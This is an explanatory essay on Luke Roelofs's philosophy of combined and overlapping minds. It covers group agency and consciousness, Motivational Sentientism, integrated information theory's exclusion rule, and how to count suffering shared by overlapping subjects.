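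Psychologists also divide the mind by how it works. Dual-system theories distinguish a fast, inflexible, evolutionarily old system from a slower, more flexible one. Both interpret the world and start actions, so Roelofs suggests we could regard both as agents, though probably only the slower one would be rational. This reading is possible, but the evidence for two kinds of processing does not by itself show that an agent carries out either kind.

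If we contain agents, it may seem strange that they never notice one another. Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, the doctoral thesis that preceded their book, suggests that a thinker takes a thought or action to be its own when it fits well enough with the thinker's other mental states. Parts of a brain that have developed together would fit so well that each would take the others' thoughts and actions to be its own. Roelofs compares them to two officials, one who decides on policies and one who carries them out. They are so used to working together that the first feels as if she simply acts, and the second feels as if each instruction is his own good idea. Roelofs does not rule out the rival view that we know directly which thoughts are ours.

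The thesis also discusses a woman who correctly thinks "I weigh 60 kilograms". If her head shares this thought and uses "I" to mean itself, it is badly wrong, even though it reasoned from the same evidence as she did. If it means her, it is using "I" for something other than itself. The 2017 paper's treatment of pronouns suggests a solution in which the head's "I" expresses the we-concept and the thought is true.

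### Jekyll and Hyde

Agents within us need not be separate pieces of brain, although these examples might suggest that they must be. In The Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict*, Roelofs shows why with a version of Jekyll and Hyde in which the two are always present, instead of taking turns, and argue over what name to give and which way the arms should move. They may have no secrets from each other, so that when Jekyll realises there is a vulnerable person in the next room, Hyde immediately sets off to attack. They may even feel the same pinprick, which makes Hyde want revenge and Jekyll wonder why it happened. They are distinct mainly because they want different things, and both sets of desires could depend on the same parts of the brain.

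Roelofs recognises Jekyll, Hyde and a less unified whole that contains them both. Counting either one person or two would miss something about the case. Ordinary inner conflict differs from theirs only in degree. In *You are both one self and many selves*, Roelofs recalls Plato's story of Leontius, who was disgusted by a pile of corpses but longed to look at it, and shouted at his own eyes when he gave in. Roelofs warns that thinking of their conflicting desires as separate selves may harm people if it makes the conflict worse.

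Roelofs uses *substrate* for whatever underlies a mental life, such as a brain, and *persona* for the self that emerges from that life, with its memories, values and personality. In *Combining Minds*, a review of Roelofs's book, Leidenhag (2022) notes that philosophers can talk past each other when one uses "subject" to mean a substrate and another uses it to mean a persona. The members of a society are separate in both ways, since each has their own brain and personality. Within one person, the number of personas can differ from the number of substrates. Jekyll and Hyde are two personas that may share one substrate. The hemispheres of a split-brain patient are two substrates that usually support what looks like one persona.

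Alfie and Bettie begin with two brains and two personalities. However close they become, they will still have two brains, but the difference between their personalities could fade until only one persona remained. Roelofs counts Rovane among the philosophers who identify people with personas, which helps explain why she would find only one agent left.

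## Can a group be conscious, and would its experience count morally?

Alfie and Bettie could form a group agent without the couple as a group feeling anything. Roelofs's 2017 argument concerns rational agency, and many people who accept that groups can be agents doubt that they have experiences. A company can be aware of a recession in the sense that it uses the information when it decides whom to hire. It is much harder to believe that there is something it is like to be the company. Kramer remarks in *What it might be like to be a group agent* that philosophers see corporate agents as the equivalent of zombies, beings that behave intelligently but experience nothing.

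Whether a group can be conscious matters because Roelofs bases morality on empathy, which they describe in Sentientism's profile *Luke Roelofs* as "a mode of understanding sentient beings". A group that reasoned well but felt nothing would seem to give us nothing to empathise with.

### What kind of consciousness matters?

Philosophers who agree that moral status depends on consciousness disagree about which kind is required. On a narrow view, only beings capable of pleasure and suffering have moral status. David Chalmers objects that this leaves out "Vulcans", imaginary creatures who are conscious but have no such feelings, and concludes that every conscious being has moral status. In *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans* (2023), Roelofs takes an intermediate position, which they call Motivational Sentientism. On this view, moral status depends on having consciousness that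 presents its subject with reasons for action. Pain does this, and a Vulcan's calm awareness that a colleague needs help might too. A creature that experienced only a patch of blue, and was never drawn to it or repelled by it, would be conscious but have no moral status.

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies defends the narrow view, that only beings capable of feelings such as pleasure or suffering have moral status, against Chalmers. Everyone in this debate agrees that zombies, which have no consciousness, lack moral status. Smithies argues that any explanation of why they lack it would also exclude Vulcans, who are conscious but have no such feelings. On this view, a group with conscious aims but no pleasure or suffering would have no moral status either.

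Under Motivational Sentientism, a group counts morally only if it has experiences of its own and some of them give it reasons to act. Alfie and Bettie already treat their reasons as "ours". It remains unclear whether the couple itself consciously experiences those reasons, as each partner does.

### When does a whole feel what its parts feel?

A thing can have a conscious part without being conscious itself. Roelofs gives the example of the solar system in *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, a blog post about their book *Combining Minds*. Roelofs is conscious as a whole organism and the solar system is not, though both contain Roelofs's brain. The difference is that the brain controls what Roelofs does and responds to what happens to them, but has almost no effect on the solar system's behaviour.

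Roelofs turns this into a rule called Conditional Experience Inheritance. A whole shares an experience with one of its parts to the extent that the experience responds to, controls and coordinates with what happens in the rest of the whole. The experience then plays the same or a similar role in the whole as in the part. For example, a pain that follows a stubbed toe and makes someone hop plays much the same role in the person as in the brain. Roelofs concludes that the person and the brain are both conscious but share a single stream of consciousness.

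Suppose a body has one brain in its head and another in its foot. If only the head brain controls the body and senses what happens to it, the body shares the head brain's experiences but not the foot brain's. If the two brains do this together, the body shares all the experiences of both, and there are three subjects: the head brain, the foot brain, and the body.

The body might still not have these experiences *together*. If the head brain tastes bread while the foot brain smells coffee, the body does both, but there may be no single experience of tasting the bread while smelling the coffee. The connection between our own two hemispheres does unify their experiences. Roelofs calls this connection "phenomenal binding", and admits the name is "just a label marking my ignorance". They suspect it has to do with how the brain integrates information.

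Some philosophers would say that experiences can be unified only if they belong to one subject. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, sets out an argument for this view. If the taste and the smell are unified, a wider experience includes both, and whoever has the wider experience also has the taste and the smell. If an experience can belong to only one subject, this subject must be the head brain, because it has the taste, and also the foot brain, because it has the smell. The two brains would then be the same subject, which contradicts the description of the case. Roelofs avoids this conclusion by denying that an experience can belong to only one subject. Subjects that overlap, as a body overlaps with its brain, can share an experience, so the body can have the taste and the smell together while each brain has only one of them. Roelofs suggests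 that a social group might have a unified consciousness exactly when its members' experiences are unified in this way.

Acting together well is not enough to unify a group's experience. Replying to a reader of the blog post, Roelofs says that two well-trained people with ordinary brains could control a single robot very smoothly without their experiences being much more unified than those of people in everyday company. The same could be true of Alfie and Bettie, though Roelofs does not say so. Implants that let them move each other's bodies and correct each other's beliefs might make the couple a seamless agent but still leave them with two separate streams of experience.

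### Nation-Brains and nations

In 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a nation of people with walkie-talkies who together simulate a human brain, each doing the job of one neuron. Functionalists hold that a system is conscious if it performs the right functions, so they seem committed to saying this nation is conscious. Block thought this counted against functionalism. Roelofs argues that the nation would be conscious, and thinks we should overcome our reluctance to see a mind in something obviously made of people.

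Roelofs does not think every system that behaves like a mind has one. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. Roelofs is inclined to doubt that the system has a mind of any familiar sort, because all the information passes through one slow bottleneck. They have the same doubt about some versions of the Nation-Brain.

Real nations are not organised like brains, and Roelofs says their functionalist account cannot by itself settle whether any nation is conscious. In a 2021 review of *Combining Minds*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes two answers the book leaves open for loosely organised groups such as companies and nations. If consciousness requires a certain level of integration, these groups may have too little to be conscious. Otherwise, they may have a highly indeterminate consciousness, in which many people's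 conflicting experiences blend with little coordination.

The second answer comes from Roelofs's panpsychism, the view that all matter is conscious. As Leidenhag explains, the book develops separate theories for panpsychists and for functionalists. On the panpsychist theory, a whole has every experience that any of its parts has, with no conditions about control or coordination, so even the solar system has experiences. Neither the functionalist theory nor the case for a conscious Nation-Brain depends on any of this.

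Combining panpsychism with Motivational Sentientism raises a problem that the functionalist theory avoids. Roelofs guesses that an electron's experience includes a blind push towards or away from something. If a push like that counted as a reason for action, moral status would extend to all matter. Roelofs could answer that being pushed differs from being presented with a reason, but would then have to explain how.

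Roelofs does not think a collective matters morally just because we call it a community. Some environmental thinkers call ecosystems "biotic communities" and infer that they matter morally. In *There Is No Biotic Community* (2011), Roelofs separates a moral sense of "community" from the senses that sociologists and biologists use and, as the title suggests, rejects the inference. The deer in a forest may still matter individually. Roelofs's later rule for sharing experiences also gives little support for the forest's moral significance, since a deer's pain does little to control or coordinate the rest of the forest.

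### Can one conscious being contain another?

Schwitzgebel thinks most theories of consciousness have trouble ruling out conscious groups. Whatever test a theory uses, such as responding intelligently to inputs or representing oneself, some groups and some parts of a brain will probably pass it. He has argued elsewhere that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Most materialists think rabbits are conscious because of how their brains are organised. They should therefore accept that aliens with a similar organisation could be conscious, even if the aliens could detach parts of their bodies and stay in contact with them. It is then hard to explain why a country could not be conscious as well.

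Schwitzgebel nevertheless rejects Roelofs's panpsychism, because he is more confident that electrons are not conscious than he could be in any philosophical argument that they are. But he thinks that every well-developed theory of consciousness has bizarre consequences, and that panpsychism therefore deserves at least a little credence.

A theorist can exclude group consciousness by adding a rule that no conscious being contains another. Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can feel pain separately. Kramer objects that the only apparent reason for this rule is to avoid awkward results, such as a swarm of bees feeling pain as one creature. François Kammerer answered Schwitzgebel with a more sophisticated ban on nested minds. Kramer thinks it shows at most that groups organised like the United States are not conscious, which leaves open whether other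 groups are.

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes a more principled rule. The theory measures consciousness by phi, which is roughly the information a system produces as a whole beyond what its parts would produce independently. A system that can be divided into parts without losing any information has a phi of zero and is not conscious as a whole. When systems overlap, the theory's exclusion rule counts only the one with the highest phi as conscious. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, points out that without this rule, the theory would imply that almost everything with interacting parts, from neurons to galaxies, has some consciousness.

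The exclusion rule gives a result for Alfie and Bettie much like Rovane's view that a single agent would replace them. As long as each brain has a higher phi than the couple, the partners are conscious and the couple is not. If better implants raised the couple's phi above either brain's, the couple would become conscious and both partners would stop being conscious. There would never be three subjects, and a tiny improvement to an implant could end two people's consciousness. Block has made a similar objection. If a tiny conscious creature took over the job of one of your neurons, either you or the creature would immediately stop being conscious, depending on which had the higher phi.

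Tononi and Christof Koch defend the rule by claiming that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and nothing more. Kramer replies that several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene, so definiteness does not limit consciousness to one level. Mørch agrees with Tononi that consciousness cannot overlap, but thinks this claim needs a better defence than the theory provides.

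List accepts that some groups are agents but uses the same theory to argue that they are barely conscious. The departments of a large organisation depend far more on their own members than on one another. Even a board of directors would function fairly well if a machine that voted at random replaced one director. And most of the thinking in any organisation happens inside individual heads. Kramer responds that groups could in principle be integrated enough for significant consciousness, though it would probably be very unlike their members' consciousness.

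List's reasons for doubting group consciousness apply much better to a corporation than to Alfie and Bettie. The couple has no departments, and replacing Bettie's contributions with random signals would wreck its reasoning. But each partner's brain would still do most of its processing internally, so List could still doubt that the couple has much consciousness of its own.

### Counting shared experiences

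If a group did share its members' experiences, we would have to decide how much those experiences count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head brain of the two-brained body suffers 5 units and its foot brain suffers 3. The body shares both experiences, so it suffers 8. Adding up every subject's suffering gives 5 + 3 + 8 = 16, while counting each experience once gives 8.

Counting every subject has strange consequences, and some philosophers have used them to argue that minds cannot overlap. Trenton Merricks argues that if persons overlapped, a haircut would be murder, because it would destroy a person who was partly made of the hair. Jonathan Simon argues that people with more neurons would contain more overlapping minds and so have a higher moral status. As Mørch reports, Roelofs and Jeff Sebo reply that perhaps only experiences matter morally. An extra subject who shares a pain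 does not create another pain. This reply seems to work for the haircut too, because the experiences of the person who included the hair continue in the person who remains after it is cut.

In *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024), Roelofs gives a more general defense of the idea that minds can overlap. A cloud minus one droplet could also count as a cloud, so one cloud in the sky contains an enormous number of overlapping clouds. By the same reasoning, a human being might contain trillions of overlapping minds. Many philosophers accept this conclusion for clouds but find it absurd for minds. Roelofs argues that the two cases are alike, and that nobody should reject a theory merely because it implies that there are many minds. The extra minds need not add any experiences, just as a 1.5-kilogram brain does not add to the weight of the 70-kilogram person it is part of.

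But counting each experience once is less attractive when subjects share very little. Roelofs and Sebo (2024), in *Overlapping Minds and the Hedonic Calculus*, ask what we should say if technology connected two brains so that they shared a single pleasure or pain. They find the question extremely hard because different examples prompt different intuitions. If Alfie and Bettie lead separate lives but share one headache, it is tempting to count it twice, since it spoils two people's evenings. But it would be odd to count a headache twice just because a person shares it with their own brain.

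We could reconcile these reactions if how bad a pain is depends on what else its subject is experiencing. A headache shared by two subjects could then harm each of them separately if their lives are very different, but not if they share almost everything. On this view, the right total for the two-brained body might lie between 8 and 16, because the body's experience as a whole differs from that of either brain.

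We would also need to know whether two people were sharing a pain. An implant might instead detect Alfie's headache and cause a similar one in Bettie. There would then be two headaches, and if each was worth 5 units, the total would be 10 on either way of counting. Alfie and Bettie might behave the same way whether they shared one headache or had two.

The question may already apply to a real case. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins joined at the head whose brains are connected. Mørch notes that Tatiana can see what both of Krista's eyes see, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's. Several philosophers, including Roelofs, have taken this as a sign that the twins' consciousness partly overlaps.

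If all of a hive mind's experiences also belong to its members, and each experience counts once, the hive adds nothing to the total. It would still have moral status, but helping it would just be helping its members. The Nation-Brain seems different, although Roelofs does not draw this conclusion. It might be in agony while the people with walkie-talkies were merely bored. Nobody else would feel that agony, so it would have to count in addition to their boredom. The case also makes it harder to see how group consciousness could be nothing more than the consciousness of the members, as Roelofs holds.

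### When the number of minds is unclear

Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* considers counting the citizens of a Nation-Brain and adding the collective mind, perhaps with a different weight. This works if the minds are cleanly separated, but the boundaries between minds are often unclear.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023), in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, argue that some versions of the following artificial system would be neither clearly one mind nor clearly many. A computer orbits a planet and stays in constant contact with 200 humanoid robots on the surface. If the computer does all the thinking, the system has one mind. If the robots do the thinking and the computer only relays messages, there are 200 minds. In intermediate versions, the computer and the robots both think. Suppose sixteen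 robots judge that half the flowers in a field are blue, and four judge that 70 per cent are. The computer might adopt the majority view or average all twenty judgements to get 54 per cent, and then send the result back for the robots to weigh against what they saw. When a robot plans to pick one flower and the computer plans to pick another, the system follows the stronger plan, whether it came from the robot or the computer.

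*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (2025) extends the point to conscious subjects in general. Many theories base consciousness on processes that come in degrees. One such theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other systems. But a piece of information could be available to 85 per cent of those systems, or to two clusters that only partly overlap. It would be surprising if every such arrangement contained a definite whole number of subjects. The number might be unclear in some AI systems and in an octopus, whose arms work partly independently of its head. Roelofs suspects that octopuses resemble split-brain patients in many ways.

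Roelofs's approach makes the number of subjects less important for welfare. If each experience counts once, we can add up the suffering in the robot system without deciding how many minds it contains. But we would still need to tell one experience from another, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson observe that there seems to be no single right way to divide even our own experience. It may be better to estimate how much suffering there is than to count separate pains. A system that resembled a Vulcan would have conscious reasons but no suffering to measure, so anyone who accepts Motivational Sentientism would need another way to weigh its interests.

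Some moral questions do depend on the number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson ask how many people would die if someone destroyed the robot system, and who has promised when one of the robots makes a promise. If the computer orders a robot to throw itself into a volcano, one person might be telling another to commit suicide, or a single person might be sacrificing something like a limb. Alphex and Betex, the machines in Roelofs's example about promises, were definitely two, though neither knew which one it was. In Schwitzgebel and Nelson's system, there may be no fact about how many parties could make a promise.
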